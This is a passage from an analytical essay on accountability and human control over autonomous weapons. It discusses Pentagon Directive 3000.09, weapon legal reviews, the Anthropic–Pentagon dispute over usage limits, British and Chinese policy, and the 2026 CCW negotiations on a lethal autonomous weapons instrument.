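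People and states can also be held accountable without a criminal trial. Jensen cites the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative inquiries that can punish individuals or change procedures without proving criminal intent. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) applies the international rules on state responsibility to wrongful acts that involve AI. Under those rules, a victim's family might see the responsible state pay compensation even if no officer went to prison.

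These replies show that autonomous weapons need not leave a gap in accountability, though armies may still fail to prevent one. Human decisions can also leave such a gap, as in the Kabul strike.

### Judgement exercised in advance

Defenders of autonomous weapons often reply that a human has already exercised judgement. The commander chose the type of target, the area and the time, and the weapon carries out that decision. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* describes careful judgement of this kind as a conscious decision about the particular situation, in which commanders draw on their training and their knowledge of the system, the target, the surroundings and the law.

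Lieblich answers that a weapon is too simple to meet the law's complex standards if commanders can foresee exactly how it will behave, and that if they can't, they have not really decided what it will do. The first claim is too strong, because a simple weapon can be lawful in simple surroundings. The CAPTOR mine, for example, responded only to hostile submarines, in deep water with no civilian objects. Its designers and the officers who placed it had settled nearly everything that mattered, and the relevant facts were unlikely to change.

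How long a judgement stays good depends on how quickly the facts change. If the chance that something important changes in any one minute is r, then

chance that the facts still hold after t minutes = (1 − r)^t

Suppose r is 1 in 100 in a busy town and 1 in 10,000 on an empty stretch of sea.

| Time since the commander's decision | Busy town | Empty sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 99.99% |
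| 30 minutes | 74% | 99.7% |
| 4 hours | 9% | 97.6% |

If a commander sends the same weapon to the sea and to the town, and it attacks four hours later, the commander will have decided almost everything about the attack at sea but very little about the one in the town. Checks by the weapon's sensors would improve the figures, but only for changes the sensors can detect.

Suppose that at 10:00 a commander sends a loitering munition to destroy a rocket launcher in an orchard half an hour's flight away. A fresh image shows nobody nearby, and the attack is lawful. The enemy then jams the radio link. At 10:20 three families fleeing the fighting stop to rest beside the launcher. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* describes a similar case, in which a drone sent to destroy a vehicle detects women and children nearby and can't contact its operator.

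The commander judged the facts carefully at 10:00, but they have changed by the time of the attack. If the commander could see the orchard at 10:30, Article 57 would require a new decision. The commander should wait if the launcher is empty, but destroying it might still be proportionate if it is about to fire on a crowded city. The earlier judgement did not settle what to do in either case because nobody had considered them.

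The commander could have added a condition, such as breaking off the attack if more than two people are within 50 metres of the launcher. That would save the families if the sensors could see them through the trees. But it would also stop the attack even when the launcher was about to hit the city, and an enemy who discovered the rule could keep three prisoners beside every launcher. The Bulletin points out that giving machines the power to refuse orders conflicts with governments' promises of human control, and that a machine may refuse by mistake.

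A time limit is more reliable because it doesn't require the weapon to understand anything. If the munition had to strike within five minutes of the commander's last look or turn back, the chance that the facts still held would be about 95 per cent at the busy town's rate of change. The army would then have to launch from closer range or keep a link that resists jamming. A pilot flying above the orchard could have seen the families, but one who bombed through cloud using the 10:00 image would have done no better than the munition. Up-to-date information and someone able to act on it would have protected the families, and a person in the cockpit does not guarantee either.

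### The rule-of-law case for criteria

The legal tradition behind Lieblich's argument also includes limits on discretion, because officials who decide every case as they see fit can favour their friends and punish people they dislike. Explicit criteria limit this by requiring officials to treat like cases alike. The same concern applies to mercy. Orwell spared a man he saw as someone like himself, and soldiers may see that likeness more readily in enemies who share their language or skin colour.

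People who know the criteria can also use them to stay safe. The red cross on an ambulance and the white flag work because both sides know beforehand what they mean. Armies usually keep their other targeting criteria secret, partly because the enemy would use them to avoid attack. Secret criteria can still make treatment more equal, but people cannot use them to avoid becoming targets. If the reports about Lavender are right, a man in Gaza who changed his phone could not have known that this raised his score.

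Written conditions are easier to audit than a commander's sense of the situation. Venkatasubramanian notes that vague legal terms let commanders defend a decision later by appealing to their own experience. This helps an honest officer explain an unusual case, but it also helps a careless one. If a written rule required images to be less than five minutes old, an investigator could check the time. Shany and Shereshevsky, who defend the soldier's freedom to choose, agree that clear rules usually increase compliance, even in the confusion of battle.

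Criteria limit the power of the people who apply them, but not of the people who write them. A government could order its forces to kill every man of fighting age in a district, and the forces could apply the order equally and record each death. The rule-of-law case is therefore much stronger for criteria that forbid attacks than for criteria that require them. A family sheltering in a hospital benefits from knowing that no officer may decide to bomb it, but a rule that nobody may spare an enemy soldier does not protect him.

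Criteria can also spread responsibility among so many people that no one seems to hold it. Trumbull calls part of this the distributed knowledge problem. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon relies on programmers, testers, intelligence units, satellite images, weather forecasters and the weapon's own sensors. Each person who contributed can cite a standard they met.

Suppose five contributors each accept a 2 per cent chance that their part is wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one part is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent. An army that attacked with a one in ten chance of a serious mistake might be reckless, even though none of the five contributors was. This can also happen without an autonomous weapon, as at Minab, where the staff and the software company each appear to have left checking the intelligence to the other.

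Recording who was responsible for each part would not solve this, because the danger comes from the combination. Someone has to add up the risks before the attack and have the power to stop it. The commander who activates the weapon is the obvious person to do this, but needs to know each contributor's likely error rate and which of their errors have a common cause. A commander who receives only a certificate that every part passed its test can't make that judgement, so the superiors who withheld the information, or never collected it, should share the blame.

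## National rules, oversight and suppliers' terms

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, usually requires three senior officials to review the whole system before the military develops a new kind of autonomous weapon, and again before fielding it. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

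### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". American diplomats explained in a 2018 paper for a UN meeting that the right level depends on the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation, and that human judgment need not mean manual control. An officer could meet the standard by approving every shot or by switching a ship's guns to automatic an hour before they fire.

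The phrase describes what a weapon must allow, so a weapon complies even if its commander barely exercises any judgement. However, a separate paragraph requires everyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's public text does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how an autonomous weapon can be approved. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

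Other provisions are closer to explicit criteria. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended, or break off or ask the operator. Its display must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Testers can check both requirements. In the earlier example of a munition sent to an orchard, the time and area limit would keep the weapon from going to another village, but would not by itself prevent an attack on the launcher after three families had sat down beside it.

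### Testing and senior approval

Engineers must check that a weapon's software meets its specification (verification) and does what its users need (validation). Testers then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, for example by using decoys. If the software changes later, they must check that its critical safety features still work.

The directive calls for unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still accomplishes its mission, but it sets no numerical limit. Showing that a weapon met a strict limit would be expensive because it would take many trials. A weapon that attacks the wrong thing once in 1,000 engagements has a more than one in three chance of completing 1,000 trials without a mistake. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error. The result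 would hold only for the software version tested, in places similar to the test sites.

| Type of weapon or system | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected | No senior review |
| Automatic defence of bases, crewed ships or crewed vehicles against objects such as missiles, with an operator supervising | No senior review |
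| The same kind of defence for uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No senior review |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming | No senior review |
| Other autonomous weapons, such as a munition that searches for launchers or a sentry gun that fires at people | Senior review before development and before fielding |
| Mines, unguided munitions, cyber tools and systems that are not weapons | Outside the directive |

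The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Before development, they must confirm that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

Whether a weapon needs this review can depend on how precisely an operator chooses the target. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that can attack only the chosen column is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that can search for any tank of that model is autonomous. A missile with both modes needs the review.

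The exemption for defensive weapons covers much of what a Patriot battery does in automatic mode. An aircraft counts as an object even with a pilot inside, and Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in 2003. There are good reasons to treat these weapons separately, since incoming missiles leave little time and armed forces have decades of experience with automatic defences. But that experience includes fatal mistakes, and a new version of a weapon with different identification software could cause others.

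The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on such waivers among the notable provisions of the defence act for 2026. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, summarises a provision that gives the defence secretary 30 days to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Part of the notice may be classified. The public knows even less about ordinary reviews. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials have rejected a weapon.

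### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and rarely publishes the results. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed new weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. Military lawyers in the service that wants the weapon normally conduct these reviews. If the weapon needs senior approval, the Pentagon's general counsel helps coordinate a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding. In Britain, lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre in Shrivenham review new weapons.

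The reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. For an autonomous weapon, that last question depends on how often the software mistakes one thing for another, which varies from place to place, so the lawyers need the testers' error rates. A sensible review would also approve the weapon only for certain conditions, such as open sea, and someone would have to make sure the commander knew those limits.

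Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to speed up reviews of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo he signed on 28 September 2026. Under it, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

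Ten days may be plenty for a gun much like one the lawyers have already cleared. For software that chooses its own targets, the lawyers' power to demand test data matters more than the number of days, because the 10 days start only once they have the information. The requirement to explain a rejection creates a useful record, but it may also make approval the easier choice for an unsure official.

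### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No updated text was public at the start of December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, has changed.

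The memorandum gives some idea of what the President wanted. It does not mention human judgement and refers to "human oversight" only when criticising America's competitors. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop could provide such control without approving each attack. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping AI use within the law.

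The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April foresees AI starting actions under human monitoring. Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV, quotes a passage saying that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI but does not supply them. It also warns against relying too much on AI output and holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks.

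The Pentagon replied that commanders remain in charge of every decision. On the day the report appeared, the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents for commanders, which its chief AI officer said would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". The newest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check whether the 2026 edition limits which actions AI may start, for example by allowing it to start a camera search but not an attack.

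### The Senate's version of human judgement

In its defence bill for 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to specify what it means. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it on its own. The first column below lists the main requirements, as described by Arms Control Today.

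| Requirement | What an inspector could check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Whether someone has a live display and a working link | How many weapons one person may supervise |
| A way to intervene or stop the weapon | Whether the stop command works, and how fast | Whether the operator will have time to use it |
| A fail-safe that allows manual control | Whether control passes to a person when a part fails | What the weapon does if the radio link fails too |
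| Adequate monitoring data | What the operator's screen shows | How much data is adequate |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Whether the records exist and are complete | What counts as the logic of trained software |
| Compliance with the law of war and rules of engagement | Whether the weapon respects a no-strike list | Whether expected civilian harm is excessive |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Whether units report what happened | What counts as a near miss |

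These requirements are much easier to check than the phrase they interpret, but a weapon could meet most of them and still shoot down a friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado was supervising its battery and could have held fire, but the data on its screen were wrong.

The repository might have helped more, because a fault that looks like bad luck to one unit may be recognisable as a pattern when many units report it. If a fault nearly causes a wrong attack once in 200 engagements, and ten units each carry out 100, most units will see it once or never. A shared repository would hold about five reports, enough for an engineer to start looking for a common cause.

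Records of target selection would help investigators most where people wrote the criteria. A Patriot's record, for example, could show that an aircraft lost 30 points for entering a prohibited area. For software trained on examples, engineers can store the image, the score and the program version, but investigators could not tell from these why the program chose the target. They could still use the records to rerun the software on the same image and see what changes its output.

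The committee's text largely follows a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The version published as U.S. Senate (2026) requires operators to keep a way to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior". The committee also took material from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). As well as banning AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, the committee's bill would forbid AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Because that phrase is undefined, it is unclear how strict the prohibition would be, which makes the detailed requirements more important.

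None of this is law yet. In mid-November, Senator Tim Kaine, a committee member, expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. No final text was public by early December.

Hegseth is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that if Congress passes no legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Senate bill would authorise a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That authority would let a command whose purpose is to field drones quickly help decide whether they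 are ready. The Pentagon's independent testing office could act as a check on the command, and the bill gives that office new duties, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

### The October 2026 audit

Rules of this kind need people to carry them out. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Pentagon's programme for the responsible use of AI. According to the report, a 2022 plan divided the programme into 64 tasks. The Pentagon had not completed 29 of them (45 per cent) as of April 2026, Military Times reported. The office in charge had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February. A council meant to help different parts of the Pentagon solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

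The audit matters for autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires the officials who review an AI weapon to confirm that there are plans to make it consistent with the 2022 plan. If the tools and guidance in that plan are unfinished, the reviewers have less to check the weapon against.

The GAO also questioned officials from 10 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

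Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 that the Pentagon had reported by February, and some were at an early stage. Finding risks can also be a sign of careful work. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a change in the enemy's behaviour can make a well-tested system unreliable, and people need to monitor the system to notice. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, although its officials had said they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

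### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

Companies that supply AI models also set criteria through their contract terms. Anthropic provided its model Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks under terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the GAO, his AI strategy of the same month directed that responsible AI should use models without usage limits that could restrict lawful military applications.

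Anthropic refused to remove its two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. Arms Control Today calls the Pentagon's coercive actions against the company unprecedented.

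Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently on its first requests for relief. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the President's order and a designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another statute, giving more weight to the Pentagon's control over its AI supply in wartime than to one company's financial losses. Both rulings were provisional, and neither settled how far a supplier may limit military use of its product.

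In June NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable it, or materially change it without approval. They must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads this as a duty to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. The memorandum leaves room for argument about whether a contractual limit gives a company the forbidden power. A company that can switch off a model remotely clearly has that power. A contract in which the government promises not to put the model in certain weapons gives the company a legal claim but no technical means of stopping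 that use.

The Pentagon's position is that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to use lawful weapons, since voters can remove those leaders, whereas a company's managers answer to its owners. Also, if a targeting system combines models from five suppliers, each with its own list of exclusions, an officer may not know during an operation which functions are available.

The argument for Anthropic's position is that a supplier knows how its product fails and should be free not to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. An "any lawful use" term also offers less protection than it seems to, because American law does not generally ban autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 prohibits no particular weapon, and the Pentagon can change the directive on its own.

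Amodei's two reasons raise different questions, which different people should settle. One is whether a model is reliable enough. That is partly a technical question, so a contract could lift the exclusion once the model passed an agreed test. The other is whether a human should make the final decision even if the machine is reliable. Congress has a much better claim to answer that moral and political question than a company or a defence secretary. Until it does, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few outside limits on what the Pentagon builds.

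That limit is fairly weak in practice. It did not keep Claude out of Maven during the war on Iran, because Anthropic's exclusion concerned fully autonomous weapons and people still approved the targets. A competitor can also accept terms that one company rejects. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The published terms bar using its technology to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those policies as they stood at the time, so a new directive should not loosen the term. But the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so the exclusion may cover few weapons.

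### Britain and China

The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) uses a phrase much like the American one, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. The second option would allow a munition to search a fixed area for an hour after losing its radio link, if someone had judged that area and hour suitable. A 2024 ministry directive adds procedures for AI projects and requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for them.

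Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The meaning of that promise depends on the word "fully". British doctrine published in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which would have excluded nearly every weapon at the time. A House of Lords committee asked the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

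China has published a definition, but a very narrow one. In a 2018 paper for a UN meeting, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while they carry out a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, situations or targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop in ways that exceed human expectations.

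If a weapon must have all five features to meet the definition, a drone that finds and kills people on its own falls outside it as soon as its makers add a stop command. A weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately would be of little use to any army, so a country that renounces it gives up almost nothing.

A second Chinese paper, from 2022, divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. The unacceptable ones closely resemble those in the 2018 list. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control, which includes people's ability to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this condition is stricter than any in Directive 3000.09, because it would rule out a munition that loses its radio link. China has not published a procedure comparable to the American senior review, so outsiders cannot tell whether its designers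 must meet this condition.

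## International rules on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva gave governments two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The conference was a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

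### From guiding principles to draft rules

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, which affirm that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles allow human involvement to take "various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could accept all 11 and still field a weapon that spent a week searching for people to attack, as long as the government maintained that this was lawful.

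An attempt to start treaty negotiations failed in 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The United States had proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct instead, but few countries supported this. The parties agreed only to hold ten more days of talks in 2022.

The expert group that carried on the work made some progress on substance, concluding in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets autonomous weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The parties then asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind it would be. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

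Support for negotiations grew quickly in the last year. When a week-long session opened in March 2026, the peace organisation WILPF counted over 40 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the group's draft. By the end of that week it counted over 70. By September the number was 76, including 70 parties to the Convention, a majority of all its parties (Human Rights Watch (2026)).

### The November mandate

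Governments came to Geneva with rival timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador leading the conference's work on autonomous weapons, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The United States proposed five years to discuss voluntary guidelines, according to *Killer robots* (Alabama Public Radio, 2026).

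The result kept Schialer's two years but not his aim of a treaty. Under the mandate, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). An instrument can be a binding protocol or a set of guidelines that a government may ignore. The expert group will recommend which it should be. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open" (Anews (2026), in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*).

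A government that opposes a treaty can therefore block it by withholding agreement on the text, on the recommendation about legal force, or on the protocol itself when the parties later meet to adopt it. It could also accept strict wording early on and then insist that the whole document be voluntary. The parties last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He agreed that human control helps to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the law of war, but wanted each state to choose its "specific forms and methods" (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine international law. This disagreement underlies much of the dispute over whether rules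 should be legally binding, because a binding duty to keep human control adds little to what states already promise if each state decides for itself what that control requires.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among 40 countries that wanted new law on autonomous weapons, but China wanted the law to cover only their use, which would leave it free to develop and build them. In September 2026 China's delegate supported further rules within the Convention and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. China's published definition of the weapons it would ban is so narrow that the ban would cover almost no weapons.

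Most governments want more than the mandate gives them. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the Convention's parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The parties decide by consensus in Geneva, so a majority there could not start negotiations over the objections of a few.

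Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the current talks, as other governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Such a treaty could contain stricter criteria because it would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind few of the countries that build the most advanced weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and five European members have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack.

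### Two tiers of rules

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, in which states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The version the ICRC supports would ban weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons that target people directly. It would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons, and where, when and on what scale armed forces use them.

The expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), follows this structure, but its bans add little to existing law. It prohibits using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war, which already forbids their use. Another clause prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. This clause is more useful because a commander who sends an untested weapon into a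 town could violate it even if the weapon hit nobody. But the draft does not specify what testing would show that a weapon's effects can be anticipated.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a much clearer ban. It would cover any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban sets an explicit criterion for target profiles that people wrote, since an inspector could read the profile and see whether it describes a person.

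The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering fighters. It also warns that police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might obtain them.

Some cases would still be disputed. A profile for tanks would be allowed, although tanks have crews. A profile for motorcycles also describes an object, but it would nearly always pick out a rider, and a profile for rifles would pick out whoever was carrying one. The drafters would have to decide whether such profiles "represent" people.

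If Kevin Heller is right that machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do, a permanent ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Such progress would weaken the ICRC's legal objections, especially if machines also learned to recognise surrender. It would not affect the ICRC's moral objection to letting an algorithm determine who dies. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told Alabama Public Radio that this was "not something that you can fix with better technology".

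The ICRC would also restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude, in the ICRC's example, a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. Unlike a tank, the bus may be a lawful target in the morning but full of commuters when the weapon detects it in the afternoon. The restriction would not protect a family sheltering beside a tank. It would stop commanders from using autonomous weapons against bridges or occupied buildings, though they could still attack those with other weapons. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the expert group's chair had removed it by the summer of 2026.

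### The draft clause by clause

The second tier of the December 2025 draft contains most of the conditions that anyone could check. It begins with a general requirement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. It then lists five measures by which states should ensure this:

- A responsible chain of command must operate the weapon, and a human must assess the legal obligations. An investigator could ask for that person's name and written assessment. The clause also asks for "due regard" for ethics, which nobody could measure.
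- The people responsible must be able to "adequately" anticipate and control the weapon's effects. They can do so by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including by learning while in use. Testers could check whether the software can alter its own limits, but they would have to decide which changes are significant.
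- People must be able to deactivate the weapon in a "timely" manner, "and/or" it must destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can switch off complies if it shuts itself down, and the clause sets no deadline for that.
- The weapon must stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects. The perimeter is easy to check against the weapon's settings and flight record.

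None of these measures requires anyone to watch the weapon while it operates. The second comes closest to a set of explicit criteria, because it names four quantities or categories that a commander can write into an order. But it gives no values for them. Suppose two commanders each send a weapon to attack vehicles and fill in every limit:

| Limit | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Mobile air-defence radars | Any military vehicle |
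| Area | 25 square kilometres | 2,500 square kilometres |
| Duration | 30 minutes | 3 days |
| Number of engagements | 1 | 200 |

Both orders set a limit for every item on the list. If civilian look-alikes are equally common and the sensors equally good, the second weapon will have 100 times as many chances to make a mistake because of its larger area alone. The draft would rule out the second order only if someone, normally the commander's own government, judged that the commander could not adequately anticipate the effects.

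A protocol could set upper limits instead. A single limit would be too strict for the open sea or too loose for a town, for the reasons Louis Kaplow gave about simple rules, but an annex could set one limit for populated areas and another for places without civilians. States would then argue about where a populated area ends, which is a much narrower question than whether control is appropriate.

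The draft says that states "should" take the five measures and introduces them with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so a government could skip one and claim that it had ensured control in some other way. Other clauses call on states to review, test and document their weapons, train the people who use them, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible".

The text became weaker before the group adopted it in September. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing predictability and reliability matters most for checkable rules, because testers can measure how often a weapon does what its designers expect. The chair also deleted a clause against making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of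 war. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)).

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners say the law should protect "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase spread quickly, partly because it turned attention from the machine to the person. Governments could agree that people must keep control without first agreeing on what autonomy is or whether to ban or regulate the weapons.

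Many treaty proposals now use the phrase "meaningful human control" to separate the weapons they would ban from those they would regulate. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) explains that the ICRC, campaigners and many governments want to ban weapons that operate without such control and to require it over all others. Both the ban and the requirement are therefore unclear if the phrase is.

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, calls users' functional understanding of a weapon a key component of human control. Supporters of such control also often mention a predictable weapon, current information about the target area, limits on time and space, and the ability to intervene.

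Critics object that none of this settles how much human control is enough. The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 made the final decision to fire, but had wrong data. The officers who laid a CAPTOR mine took no part in its attack, but they knew it would fire only at a hostile submarine. One delegate might find meaningful control in both cases, another in neither, and a third only in the case of the mine.

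Defenders of the phrase can reply that the law of war itself relies on vague words such as "feasible" and "excessive". Courts clarify such words case by case, but this works poorly for weapons because few targeting decisions reach a court and armies keep the records secret. The phrase is useful for stating a treaty's purpose, but inspectors would need something more definite, such as a maximum time between a commander's last look at the target area and the attack.

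Diplomats have moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control" without making it more precise. The term "context-appropriate" makes the required level of control depend on the circumstances, and in practice the state using the weapon assesses them. By September, delegates were discussing the words "control and human judgment". According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said for the record that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed an event alongside the talks whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

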